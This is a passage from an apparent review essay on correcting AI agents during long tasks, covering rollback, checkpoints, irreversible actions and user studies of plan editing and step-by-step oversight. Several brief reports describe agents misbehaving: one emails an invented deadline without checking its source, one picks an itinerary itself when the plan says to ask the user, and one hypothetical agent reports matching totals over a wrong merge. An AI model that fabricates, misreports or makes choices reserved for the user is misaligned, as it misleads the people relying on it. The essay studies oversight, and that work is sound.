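The agents clearly used the new information, and most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. But no agent received the complete, correct request at the start, so the results do not show how many failures the interruption caused. Opus 4.5 might have completed little more than 55% of the tasks even with that request. All six models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

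In the addition tasks, the message raised or lowered the average number of actions per run by less than one. But the models generated more tokens (short pieces of text), from 38 more for Qwen3 to 1,699 more for Haiku 4.5. In the retraction tasks, all six models took fewer actions than in the comparison runs, by 1.7 to 8.1 on average. This may be only because the request was easier without the extra constraint.

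The effect of the message's timing varied by model. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through, while Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models cope worse with late changes. However, their published figures for Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical at three of the four timings on every website, so at least one set probably contains a copying error.

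One failure shows that the agent has to update what it has already entered, as well as read the user's new message. The user had asked it to compare walking and driving times to a university in Pittsburgh, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a local attraction. The agent left the old starting point in the map's form and answered from the old route. In a successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering.

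### Reconnecting to the old plan

The steps that a change has invalidated are easier to find when each step has a record of what it needs. The robot planner in Yuan and Holladay's *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) keeps such a record. The robot has to discover properties it cannot see, such as whether a drawer is locked or a pen has ink. It plans as if every property will be favourable, tests each one during the run and adapts the plan to the result.

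As in STRIPS, every action has preconditions and effects. For each hidden property, the planner stores whether the robot has checked it and whether the result was positive. This separates "not yet tested" from "tested and false", which call for different responses.

Suppose the robot has to move a mug and a can onto a mat, and it finds by pushing the mug that the mug will not move. The planner follows the new state through the remaining steps and removes those that can no longer work, including picking up and placing the mug. The step that tests the can stays in the plan. If the arm is in the wrong position for that step, the planner looks for a "bridge", a short sequence of actions that satisfies the step's preconditions. If it finds none, it looks for a bridge to each later step in turn, and it makes a new plan only if it cannot reach any of them.

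Yuan and Holladay compared this method with replanning from scratch in eight simulated settings, with 20 trials each. Reuse saved the most time with six containers. In the 12 trials there in which both methods succeeded, planning during the run took 22 seconds instead of 237 (91% less), and the whole job took 65% less time. The robot also completed 19 of the 20 trials instead of 13. In the simpler of two drawer settings, reuse was slower, at 181 seconds against 146. The robot also carried out 15 actions there instead of 11, so reusing a plan can lead to more actions than replanning.

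The savings depend on an explicit model of the state, which lets a program test whether a step is still valid without interpreting a sentence. In a similar model of the spreadsheet job, step 3 would have required the fact "records with the same name belong to the same customer". That fact would have been marked as unchecked, so the harness would have had to test it before the merge. However, Yuan and Holladay defined the properties for each setting in advance, while an agent working on an unfamiliar file starts with no such list.

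### How checkpoints and rollback work

Most agents have no such model of their work, so their harnesses save earlier states and return to them. In Claude Code, the user types `/rewind` or presses Escape twice to see a list of the messages sent during the session. The user then picks one and restores the files, the conversation or both to that point. Restoring the conversation also puts the chosen message back in the input box for editing.

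The user can therefore return the conversation to a point that the files do not match. Anthropic notes that rewinding does not undo most edits by subagents and normally misses changes made outside the session. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same gap for shell commands in the company's toolkit for building other agents, and CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes it in a rival product.

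In the spreadsheet run, this gap could hide the mistake completely. Suppose the manager rewinds to the start, but the file stays merged because the script ran from the shell. The agent no longer has a record of the merge, so it opens a file with 202 customers and finds no duplicates. It then calculates the same wrong totals, and this time the trace does not contain the figure 10.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves and restores an agent's context together with the files in its workspace. The system saves a checkpoint of both at every decision by the model. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The harness then restores the files and context from that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue. It takes the results of tool calls made before the checkpoint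 from a log instead of running them again.

The researchers tested the system on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. Each time the agent submitted its work, a program returned the first unmet requirement. The researchers also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The results below are for GPT-5.4.

| What happens after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
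| The agent continues from where it is | 62.2% |
| Rollback of files and context, with a note | 87.8% |
| Rollback of files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Rollback of files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
| Rollback of context only, with a note | 43.9% |

Rolling back the agent's context without its files was much worse than not rolling back at all. The manager faces the same mismatch between the agent's history and its files after a rewind that misses the shell script. Rolling back without a note was also worse than continuing, probably because the agent repeated attempts that had already failed.

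Zhuang and colleagues also compared rolling back with restarting, in which the harness reset the files and gave the agent notes from its previous attempts. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent completed 74 (83.1%) with rollback, 70 (78.7%) when it continued and 63 (70.8%) when it restarted. On MettleBench, restarting did better than continuing. Ordinary operations in those tasks often destroy something the agent needs later, so a damaged run can be hard to save by continuing.

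One MettleBench task required the agent to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, including six faulty ones that had to stay unchanged. When the agent used a wrong setting, the cataloguing program overwrote all six. An agent that continued could only make imitations of the lost files. An agent that restarted got the originals back each time but lost its finished repairs, and in 26 attempts it never met every requirement at once. An agent that rolled back to the moment before cataloguing kept the repairs, changed the setting and completed the task.

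In these tests, the agent received a reliable signal that something was wrong, but a user whose run has failed silently has no such signal. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model reviews the run at intervals, or when the agent requests a review, and decides whether to roll back. The system then looks for the latest checkpoint that does not contain the cause of the failure. In the spreadsheet run, this would be the state after step 2, which keeps the corrected dates and amounts.

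Yu and colleagues also separate what the agent should remember after a rollback from what it should forget. For example, the agent should remember that two companies are called Harbor Supply, which is still true and would help it avoid a second bad merge, but forget that the file contains 202 customers, which is false once the harness has restored the file. With this separation, their system's average success rate was up to 6.57 percentage points higher than those of the other methods they tested.

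### What a rollback cannot undo

AgentRewind restores only files in its workspace, so it does not undo sent messages or purchases. In one *CUA-Recovery* case, GPT 5.5 emailed a colleague a project summary with an invented deadline, without opening the project document. In another, an agent miscounted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. Outside a simulation, restoring the desktop would not recall the email or cancel the order.

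An agent can offset some effects of an action with a second action, called a compensation. In an example from *Atomix* (2026), an agent that has booked a holiday can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot take back the confirmation email. *Atomix* therefore lets tools run but delays their permanent effects until the whole transaction is ready.

Undoing an action may also require preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) requires a tool that deletes a database to first save a copy and provide a script that restores it. External emails and payments can't be undone, so the harness holds them until higher-priority agents have finished. A similar delay at step 8 would have given the manager more time, but with a message that read "Totals match", the manager had no reason to use the extra time.

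*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation can itself fail. An error message also does not prove that an action had no effect. A payment may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived. Rolling back can then add to the damage. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how a restored agent can repeat a bank transfer under a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a separate transfer.

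Users may not know in advance which steps cannot be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) reports that the common labels for agent tools can mark a tool as destructive but do not directly state how to reverse its effects, who may reverse them or how long they can be reversed. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services record which task each action belongs to, so they could reverse all of a task's effects together. Until services do this, rollback systems can at best record a compensating action for each remote change, as *Planarian* (2026) does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares several such systems and finds that none removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached an outside service.

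### What each remedy costs

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes a mistake at step 10 of a 40-step job. The user discovers it after step 27, when 17 more steps have run, six of which used the result of step 10. Whatever the user chooses, steps 28 to 40 still have to run.

| | Local repair | Rollback to just before step 10 | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work kept | Steps 1–9 and 11 later steps | Steps 1–9 | None |
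| Steps redone | 7 | 18 | 27 |
| Chance that all redone steps go right, at 98% each | 87% | 70% | 58% |
| What the user must know | Which step was wrong, how to correct it, which later steps used its result, and how to reverse their effects | Which checkpoint comes before the mistake, and how to prevent a repeat | That the result is wrong, and how to prevent a repeat |

Local repair takes by far the fewest steps but requires the most from the user, who must find all six dependent steps. If the user overlooks one, the final result will still contain the mistake. With a rollback, the user does not have to trace those dependencies but must choose a point before the mistake. A user who blames step 14 and rolls back to just before it will redo 14 steps and keep the mistake.

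Compared with restarting, a rollback saves only the nine steps before the mistake. If each step takes 20 seconds, the rollback saves three minutes, so a user who would need six minutes to find step 10 in the record would finish sooner by restarting, even if certain to find it. If each step takes two minutes, the rollback saves 18 minutes, and the six-minute search saves time on average if the chance of finding the mistake is better than one in three. This assumes that a user who doesn't find the mistake loses only the six minutes and then restarts.

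In the failed coding runs studied in *Failure as a Process*, decisive mistakes typically came early. This strengthens the case for restarting, because rolling back to a point before an early mistake saves few steps. If the only checkpoint is from before step 1, as it would be in Claude Code after a single message, a rollback repeats all 27 steps, just as a restart would. Restarting is then reasonable given these options, and doesn't necessarily mean that the user is impatient or careless.

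However, a restart repeats steps 1 to 9, which were right the first time, and at 98% reliability per step there is about a 17% chance that at least one of them goes wrong. The user also has to change the request. Given a fresh copy of the spreadsheet and the same instruction to "clean the data", the agent may well merge the two Harbor Supplies again.

Restarting is much less attractive once a run has had effects outside the computer. To avoid sending an email twice, for example, the user has to read the record after all to find out what the agent has already sent and to whom.

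## Experiments with users: reviewing and editing the plan before the run

The manager can prevent the bad merge most easily before the run starts, when changing step 3 to "remove duplicates by customer number" takes a few seconds. But the manager has to notice from the text of the plan that step 3 needs changing. In experiments, people often missed flaws in plans, and their edits sometimes damaged correct plans.

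### Four ways of working with the same agent

For their study, He and colleagues recruited 347 people online to work through six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, along with a few outliers, and analysed the results of the remaining 248. The tasks were to exchange currency, pay a credit card bill, book a television repair, set alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. For each task, every participant started from the same plan, and three of the six plans had flaws.

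These 248 participants were in four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan before the run, one could step in during the run, one could do both and one could do neither. Editing meant rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Participants who could step in saw each tool call before it ran. They could approve it, send the agent feedback, or choose the tool and fill in its details themselves. Nobody could return to the plan once the run had begun.

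He and colleagues used three main scores:

- Plan quality runs from 1 to 5. A plan scores 1 if it fails to cover the request, 2 if it covers the request but breaks the format the agent needs, 3 if a step calls for the wrong action, 4 if a detail is missing or wrong, and 5 if it is correct and complete.
- Execution accuracy is the share of runs with a correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as another flight search, do not count against a run.
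- Calibrated trust compares the quality of the plan with the participant's answer when asked whether it would give a correct outcome. Participants score 1 if they trust a plan of quality 5 or distrust any other plan, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who trusted every plan would average 0.5 on calibrated trust, because half of the original plans were correct. The four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51.

All the participants who could not edit judged the same six texts, so their scores show how often they trusted each plan. On average, they trusted the flawed plans 87% of the time, and the correct plans just as often. The last four columns of the table show how often each group got a correct result.

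| Task | Plan quality | After editing | Trusted the unedited plan | Neither | Edited only | Stepped in only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| 2. Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| 3. Book a repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| 4. Set alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 96% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
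| 5. Book flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 85% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| 6. Plan a trip | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

### Where editing helped and where it did harm

Editing improved only the currency plan. The request was for two trades, but the plan put both under one main step. The agent made only one tool call per main step, so the second trade never happened. Splitting the step would have fixed the plan, and a tutorial had explained the one-call rule, yet few participants who could edit got a correct result. None of those who could only step in during the run got one. They could not add a step for the second trade, even if they noticed it was missing.

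The three correct plans and the repair plan all got worse on average after editing. For the alarms, the drop in plan quality also led to significantly more wrong results. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined, so some may have removed details that the agent needed. The figures may understate the damage, because He and colleagues excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

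The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the task almost always failed. One step was to show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose one. When the agent ran unattended, it made the choice itself and usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. It is not obvious that editing the plan would have helped. When people could check each action and step in, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. This was the only task on which stepping in produced a significant gain.

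The bad merge in the spreadsheet run is a similar failure, because the agent carried out a reasonable step in the wrong way. Across the experiment, about a third of the runs with a correct plan failed. In nearly half of those failures, the agent called the right tool with a wrong detail. In most of the others, the agent could not complete a tool call.

These results also expose a weakness in the measure of trust. Calibrated trust measures whether people agree with experts about the text of a plan, not whether they can predict what the agent will do. The credit card plan counted as flawed but gave a correct result in 78% of the unattended runs, so a participant who trusted it scored zero for a judgement that was probably right about the outcome. The trip plan counted as sound, so a participant who distrusted it also scored zero, although the run was very likely to fail.

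He and colleagues conclude that stepping in during the run helps more consistently than editing the plan. The averages support only a weak version of this. People who stepped in without editing got 53% of their results right, compared with 54% for people who did neither, so the benefit came mostly from the trip.

### The effort of taking part

Participants also filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Editing the plan increased the mental demand, time pressure and frustration they reported. Stepping in increased their effort and affected how well they thought they had performed. One participant called the planning challenging and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

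People who could edit the plan were less confident in it than people who could do neither, but their doubts were no more accurate. Overall trust in the agent did not differ between the groups. In this experiment, then, editing did not give people a false feeling of control.

### What survives from an old model

The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, and newer models write far fewer faulty plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), He, Kim and colleagues, a separate team, had three OpenAI models plan answers to the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini wrote 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini wrote five.

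The success rates in the table are therefore out of date, and current agents are not limited to one tool call per step. But fewer faults do not make the remaining ones easier to spot. At GPT-5-mini's rate, one plan in 40 is faulty. If readers distrusted 13% of faulty plans and 13% of correct ones, as the participants without editing did on average, they would have to read about 300 plans to catch one fault, and would wrongly doubt nearly 40 correct plans. The 200 questions were short, so faults could be more common on longer jobs. The experiment doesn't show whether people read a plausible plan more critically when a newer model wrote it.

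The design also didn't test the value of what users know about their own work, which may be the best reason to show them the plan. The participants were doing someone else's tasks, so everything they needed to know was in the task description. The sales manager may remember that there are two companies called Harbor Supply, which the agent can learn only from the file or the manager. Testing the value of such knowledge requires participants who bring their own work.

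### Planning and working in turns

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied researchers working on open questions from their own projects. Cocoa is a document editor with a built-in agent that searches and summarises scientific papers. The user highlights a question, the agent proposes several plans, and the chosen plan becomes an editable list in the document. The user can assign each step to the agent or do it themselves. The agent stops and waits when it reaches one of the user's steps.

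The design borrows from computational notebooks, in which data scientists run a program in small pieces and look at each result before going on. A Cocoa user can run the whole plan or one step at a time, correct the result of a step, and then change the steps that follow. If an edit makes later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them with new ones. Users can therefore fix a gap in the plan that they discover during the run. The participants with the missing currency trade could not do this, because they could discover the gap only after it was too late to edit the plan.

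In the main experiment, 16 researchers used the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o, through both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window. They rated Cocoa higher for how easily they could steer it towards something helpful, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa below the chat on this measure. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use.

The researchers also spent less of the session passively inspecting results with Cocoa (34%) than with the chat (54%). They spent 15% of the session improving results or completing steps in Cocoa, compared with 3% asking for corrections in the chat. They spent a similar amount of time planning with each.

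Participants kept most of the proposed steps. Across all sessions, they completed 86 steps, edited 28, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four. Several of these changes were responses to a step's output. One participant added a step asking for possible next steps after seeing the agent's summaries. Another deleted a search about autonomous vehicles after deciding that the subject was a distraction. Neither had to foresee a problem from the plan alone.

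However, the participants did not find Cocoa's results more useful, and the median usefulness rating was 3.5 for both systems. Feng and colleagues note that usefulness may depend on many things besides the interface, such as how much a researcher had already thought about the question. Their steerability score is also a user rating, whereas the measure that Wang and colleagues proposed compares runs. The experiment is good evidence that people felt more in control and acted on it, but it did not test whether they reached better answers.

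The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of a visible plan. The chat lacked an editable plan, assignable steps and a panel for correcting results, and any of these could account for the difference. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a chat required to show an editable plan first would also have been a strong comparison.

Seven of the 16 researchers then used Cocoa for a week. In the laboratory, most participants had given every step to the agent, including steps that Cocoa had assigned to the user, partly from curiosity and partly for lack of time. During the week, the seven kept more steps for themselves, such as deciding on strategy, reading papers closely and developing the main idea. One regularly kept the last step because it concerned the project's innovation and they did not trust the agent with it. These seven had volunteered to continue, so they may have liked Cocoa more than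 the others did. Still, the change suggests a short session may not show how people divide work with an agent once they know it.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies co-planning to a general agent that browses the web and runs code. Its users can add, edit or remove the steps of a plan, as He, Kim and colleagues note. In part of Magentic-UI's evaluation, a language model played the user. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the agent got 30.3% right by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about the task. An agent can evidently gain a lot from a user who shares relevant knowledge. The simulation is a poor guide to whether a person would find a flaw, but other researchers have used Magentic-UI to test this with real people.

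### Changing part of a plan

A user who finds a flaw still has to get it fixed without breaking the rest of the plan. He, Kim and colleagues studied this problem by building AMBIPOM, a prototype that displays a plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four specialised agents, and each arrow shows that one subtask needs the result of another. The arrows record some of the information that STRIPS kept and ordinary to-do lists omit.

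The researchers classify changes to a plan by mode, scope and level. The mode is semantic if the user describes the change in words and structural if the user edits the graph directly. The scope is global if the change concerns the whole plan and targeted if it concerns selected steps. The level is low for a single addition, edit or deletion, and high for an operation such as merging several steps or splitting one.

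Let P be the current plan and Δ the user's comment. For a global comment, the model writes the whole plan again:

P′ = planner(P, Δ)

For a targeted comment, the user selects a part S. The model rewrites only that part, and the software fits it back into the rest:

P′ = planner(S, Δ) ⊕ (P ∖ S)

The new part must accept the same inputs and supply the same outputs as the old one. When the user edits the graph directly, the software calls a model only for the automatic merge and split functions.

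Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory tried two versions of the system. The basic version offered global comments and single edits, and the advanced version added targeted comments, merging and splitting. Participants answered four questions with each version, starting from plans that could contain errors. One question was about the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players, whom the agents first had to identify from their awards.

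The success rates correspond to 37 correct answers out of 52 with the basic version and 33 out of 52 with the advanced one. A difference of four answers is too small to show that the extra features did harm, but they did not produce the improvement the researchers expected. Participants took about eight minutes per question with both versions. They found graph editing less mentally demanding in the advanced version, but performed about 45 operations per question with it, compared with 30 in the basic version. As with Cocoa, the richer interface improved part of the experience but produced no measured improvement in the result.

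Participants weighed effort against risk when they chose how to make a change. Editing the graph by hand took a lot of work but was predictable. A global comment was easy to write, but one participant compared it to rolling dice and avoided it because they feared the model would ruin the plan. Most comments gave exact instructions, such as splitting a step. Only nine of 178 described a problem and left the solution to the model.

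Ten of the 13 participants inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. The sessions lasted from 70 minutes to almost three hours. Many participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted plausible ones, which He, Kim and colleagues attribute to fatigue. A manager who reviews plans all day may tire in the same way, so the quality of their reviews could depend on how many plans they have already reviewed.

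### What happened to the rest of the plan

He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well models follow instructions to repair a plan. They started with 200 correct plans, broke them in 1,150 ways and gave a model an instruction that described the repair. For the mathematical problems, they then ran the repaired plans. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Repair | Rewrite the whole plan | Rewrite the selected part | The same, with the whole plan in view | Write a list of edits |
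|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Change a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |

The percentages exclude repairs that the software could not apply, which were 21% of the lists of edits and far fewer of the others.

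Rewriting the selected part worked well when the user wanted to reword a step. It failed badly when a step was missing or parallel steps had to be merged, because these repairs change how information flows between steps. Showing the model the whole plan helped, but a complete rewrite still worked better.

The manager's correction to step 3 is easy because it changes only the description of one step. If some customers had no number and the plan needed a new step to look them up, the later steps would have to use the result of that lookup. A button that rewrote only step 3 could not change those later steps.

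Complete rewrites were also less destructive than participants feared. For every type of repair, they preserved on average at least 97% of the steps that should have stayed the same. However, the instructions for these rewrites were precise and named the steps by number, while those for selected parts referred only to "the selection", so some of the gap between the methods may come from wording. People who don't know exactly what is wrong would give vaguer instructions, and a complete rewrite might then change more.

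Faults that models had made themselves were harder to repair than the artificial ones. The researchers used GPT-5.4 as a simulated user to try to fix the 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo. By the published rates, global comments repaired about 20 and targeted comments only one. Many of these plans had several connected faults, and the simulated user first had to find them. A person who reviews a plan line by line would face the same difficulty.

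### The dispute over plan modes

Programmers have the most experience with approving plans, and they disagree about whether it is still worthwhile. In a plan mode, a coding agent investigates and proposes an approach before it changes any code. The technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart, 2026) reports in *Plan Mode才成标配，就有人宣布它「已死」* that Claude Code began clearly separating planning from execution in mid-2025, and that its main competitors had followed by March 2026. Google announced its version that month in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026). This version also asks the user questions before it proposes a strategy.

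In September 2026, the software developer Nadeem argued that these modes were losing their value. Nadeem had believed earlier that year planning would become the most important part of building software with AI, and had launched a programming app, Nuanced, around that idea. The app discussed the task with the user, asked about ambiguities and produced a long specification for approval before any work began. Nadeem (2026) explains in *Plan mode is dead* why this approach failed.

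Nadeem says a plan has two purposes. The first is to give the agent precise enough instructions, which matters less as models get better at exploring a project and making reasonable assumptions. The second is to help people understand what they are building. Nadeem considers this more important than ever but thinks a plan is the wrong way to do it.

Early users of Nuanced showed little interest in the specifications. The specifications were long, and Nadeem found it hard to concentrate on text that a model had written. The company responded by adding a guided tour of each specification, which put even more text on the screen. The app also made users decide what they wanted before they could start building, although a first attempt often changes what a person wants. Nadeem therefore distinguishes planning, which continues throughout the work, from a plan, which is a document produced at one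 point.

The experiments support parts of this argument. Participants in Cocoa's trials used early results to revise later steps, as Nadeem describes, and the 248 people who worked on everyday tasks gained little from a separate review stage. The evidence for the claim about instructions is more mixed. GPT-5-mini wrote few faulty plans, but the older models that Liu and colleagues tested all fixed fewer software bugs without a plan. An agent may also write a plan for its own use without asking anyone to approve it.

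The failure of one product is weaker evidence about plan modes in general, because users who ignore a long specification might still read eight short lines. Neither Nadeem nor the other programmers in this dispute offer measurements of what users understood with or without a plan.

Machine Heart collected two replies from the discussion that followed. A commenter who claimed to work on Claude Code mostly agreed, describing plan mode as essentially a reminder to the model to plan before writing code. The commenter used it less as models became better at understanding what a user wanted. For complicated changes to central parts of a system, the commenter sometimes asked Claude for explanatory documents, diagrams or an interactive demonstration, and attached them to the finished work for colleagues. These separate explanations can describe the change that the agent actually made.

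The other commenter defended plan mode for large projects and complex tasks because it lets developers understand the agent's strategy and examine its design before the agent writes the code. Without that stage, the commenter warned, developers could gradually lose their understanding of the code, and their reviews could become a formality. The commenter worried most about weaker developers, who might appear to produce more without understanding the system.

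*Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson in Anthropic's training course, similarly recommends that engineers start in plan mode and correct the plan before Claude writes any code, because otherwise colleagues have nothing to review until the change is finished.

This defence assumes that people examine the plan when they have the chance. In *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる*, the developer 竹内 (2026) describes approving long plans without much thought because they looked plausible. The model followed each plan faithfully, but the plans took different approaches, and the project ended up with duplicate functions and conflicting ways of doing the same thing. The developer replaced plan mode with a short prompt that makes the agent question the user step by step, and kept a record of each decision. This is one person's experience, but it resembles that of participants who left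 plans unchanged because they looked fine.

Other developers have abandoned plan modes for different reasons. Jeff (2026), in *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*, no longer sees a need for them because models now plan without asking permission. Ronacher hardly used Claude Code's version because early releases kept interrupting with permission requests. In a thread about Google's programming tool Antigravity, *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?*, one user missed the button for requesting a plan. Another had been looking for a way to stop the agent from making plans, because they already wrote detailed ones and did not want it to drift from them.

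*The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (Leth, 2026) gives an example of what a knowledgeable reader can contribute. Claude Code proposed storing a user's list of categories in an app's settings. Leth, a developer, asked what would happen with two devices. The app's settings did not sync, so the categories would not have appeared on the second device. The agent moved them to the main database, which required several additions to the design.

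Leth objects to finished-looking plans because they present deliberate choices and arbitrary defaults in the same tone. Readers then correct the details and leave the underlying choice alone. Leth thought to ask about two devices because of experience with earlier apps, not because of the proposal's wording. But Leth could ask this only because the agent had said where it intended to store the list. If the spreadsheet plan had read "remove duplicate customers, matching by name", the manager could at least have questioned the matching rule.

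## Experiments with users: correcting single steps during the run

A user who edits a plan has to judge each step before the agent has touched the data. If the agent instead stops after step 3, the user can see, for example, which records it merged and which column it compared. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* with PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that stops at important steps and lets users correct them one at a time. Participants felt more in control with PISTA than with an ordinary agent and could explain its work in more detail, but they completed almost the same share of their tasks with either agent.

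### Why people hesitated to edit

Sabouri and colleagues first watched eight people use a simpler prototype to calculate the cost of restocking a food warehouse. The agent wrote a plan, carried out one step and waited for a click before starting the next. At each stop, it described the step, highlighted the cells it had changed and offered an Edit button. If the user asked for three decimal places, for example, the agent redid that step and updated the later ones.

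All eight users found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated to do it. They could not predict how an edit would affect later steps, so even small changes felt risky. They also could not undo a step or compare two versions.

Four participants complained that the highlighting showed which values had changed but not how the agent had calculated them. They could click a cell to read its formula, but this was impractical for a large range. Participants were also often unsure what to check, and all of them wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest possible problems.

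PISTA responded to these complaints. Before the run, it lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. At each stop, it explains the step and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of the cells. PISTA also suggests questions and edits, and it keeps the old version when an edit changes later steps.

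### How one correction spreads

Some edits affect only the current step. If an edit changes data or a calculation that later steps depend on, PISTA creates a branch. It regenerates all the later steps from the corrected state and keeps the original sequence, so the user can switch between the two and compare them.

Suppose the agent in the spreadsheet run worked like this. The manager overlooks the problem at step 3 but notices at step 7 that the draft email mentions only one Harbor Supply. The manager goes back to step 3 and types "match on customer number".

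| Step | Original branch | New branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Open the file and fix the formats | Shared | Shared |
| 3. Remove duplicates | Matches names and removes 10 records | Matches numbers and removes 9 |
| 4. Look for missing values | None found | None found |
| 5. Total sales by customer | 202 customers, one Harbor Supply with $24,550 | 203 customers, two Harbor Supplies with $18,400 and $6,150 |
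| 6. Check the totals | Totals match | Totals match |
| 7. Draft the email | Wrong table attached | Correct table attached |

The number of customers and the two Harbor Supply lines help the manager choose between the branches, but step 6 does not, because it passes in both.

PISTA saves the state of the spreadsheet at every step, so customer 2210 reappears in the new branch. But a branch restores only the spreadsheet, so it could not unsend an email that the agent had already sent.

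The manager also has to review steps 4 to 7 again, because the agent regenerates them and could make a mistake in a step the manager had already approved.

### What the comparison found

Sixteen people then completed one task with PISTA and another with a baseline version without its special features. The baseline applied all its changes directly to the spreadsheet and wrote a summary. Twelve participants were graduate students, and the other four worked in financial analytics. The tasks were adapted from questions on Excel forums and involved prices, revenue and duplicate entries that differed only in capitalisation. Each task had five requirements.

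| Average per participant | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts sent | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points in the participant's explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The paper gives two prompt counts for PISTA without explaining the difference. They differ by almost exactly one prompt per person, so the lower count may leave out each participant's opening request. If so, 3.18 is the fairer figure to compare with 4.00.

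Prompts were also less than half as long with PISTA as with the baseline. One participant wrote a long request with the baseline, describing the formula, the column, the price sheet and which items to count, but with PISTA asked it to apply the price formula to orders 1 to 7. Even on the higher prompt count, participants typed about 41 words per session with PISTA, compared with about 111 with the baseline.

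After each task, participants explained what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted how often they described a step, a reason for a change, a formula, an error or a specific part of the sheet. Participants gave significantly more of these details after using PISTA, though some of this may be recall, since PISTA had just shown them an explanation of each step.

Participants also rated PISTA significantly higher for how well they could guide it, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Fifteen used branching, typically three times. Only six were recorded using the display of formulas and cell ranges, although others may have read it without clicking.

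### More understanding, similar results

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better tools for reviewing the result. Their experiment does not compare these two options, because baseline users received a finished spreadsheet and a summary, without PISTA's formulas, suggested questions or saved versions. A tool that offered all of these after an uninterrupted run might have worked just as well.

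The success rates also give little support to the claim. With 16 people and five requirements each, the difference between 0.53 and 0.50 is about two requirements out of 80. Participants detected about six more issues in total with PISTA, but that count includes issues the tool flagged, and the researchers report no statistical test for the difference.

Detecting more issues may have helped so little because participants still had to explain what they wanted instead. Sabouri and colleagues found that once people could go straight to a faulty step, the remaining difficulty was wording the correction. The manager can easily write "match on customer number", but will find it harder to describe the right rule when some customers have two numbers and others have none.

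One participant said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking because they trusted PISTA more. This could be reasonable if they had already examined each step. Sabouri and colleagues argue that PISTA supports calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the agent's reliability, and report that people who checked more carefully trusted the output more. But almost half of the requirements remained unmet with PISTA, nearly as many as with the baseline, so the results gave participants little reason to trust it more. Watching an agent work can evidently increase trust without a matching increase in accuracy.

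This is one remark from a small study with tasks of about 15 minutes. Participation may matter more in longer tasks, where an early mistake affects more work. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that they relied more on participants' own judgments of how much control they had than on objective measures.

### Earlier tools for data analysis

Two systems from 2024 had already split an AI's data analysis into parts that people could inspect and change. Both used versions of GPT-4, which made more mistakes than current models, but the experiments with them also measured what people noticed.

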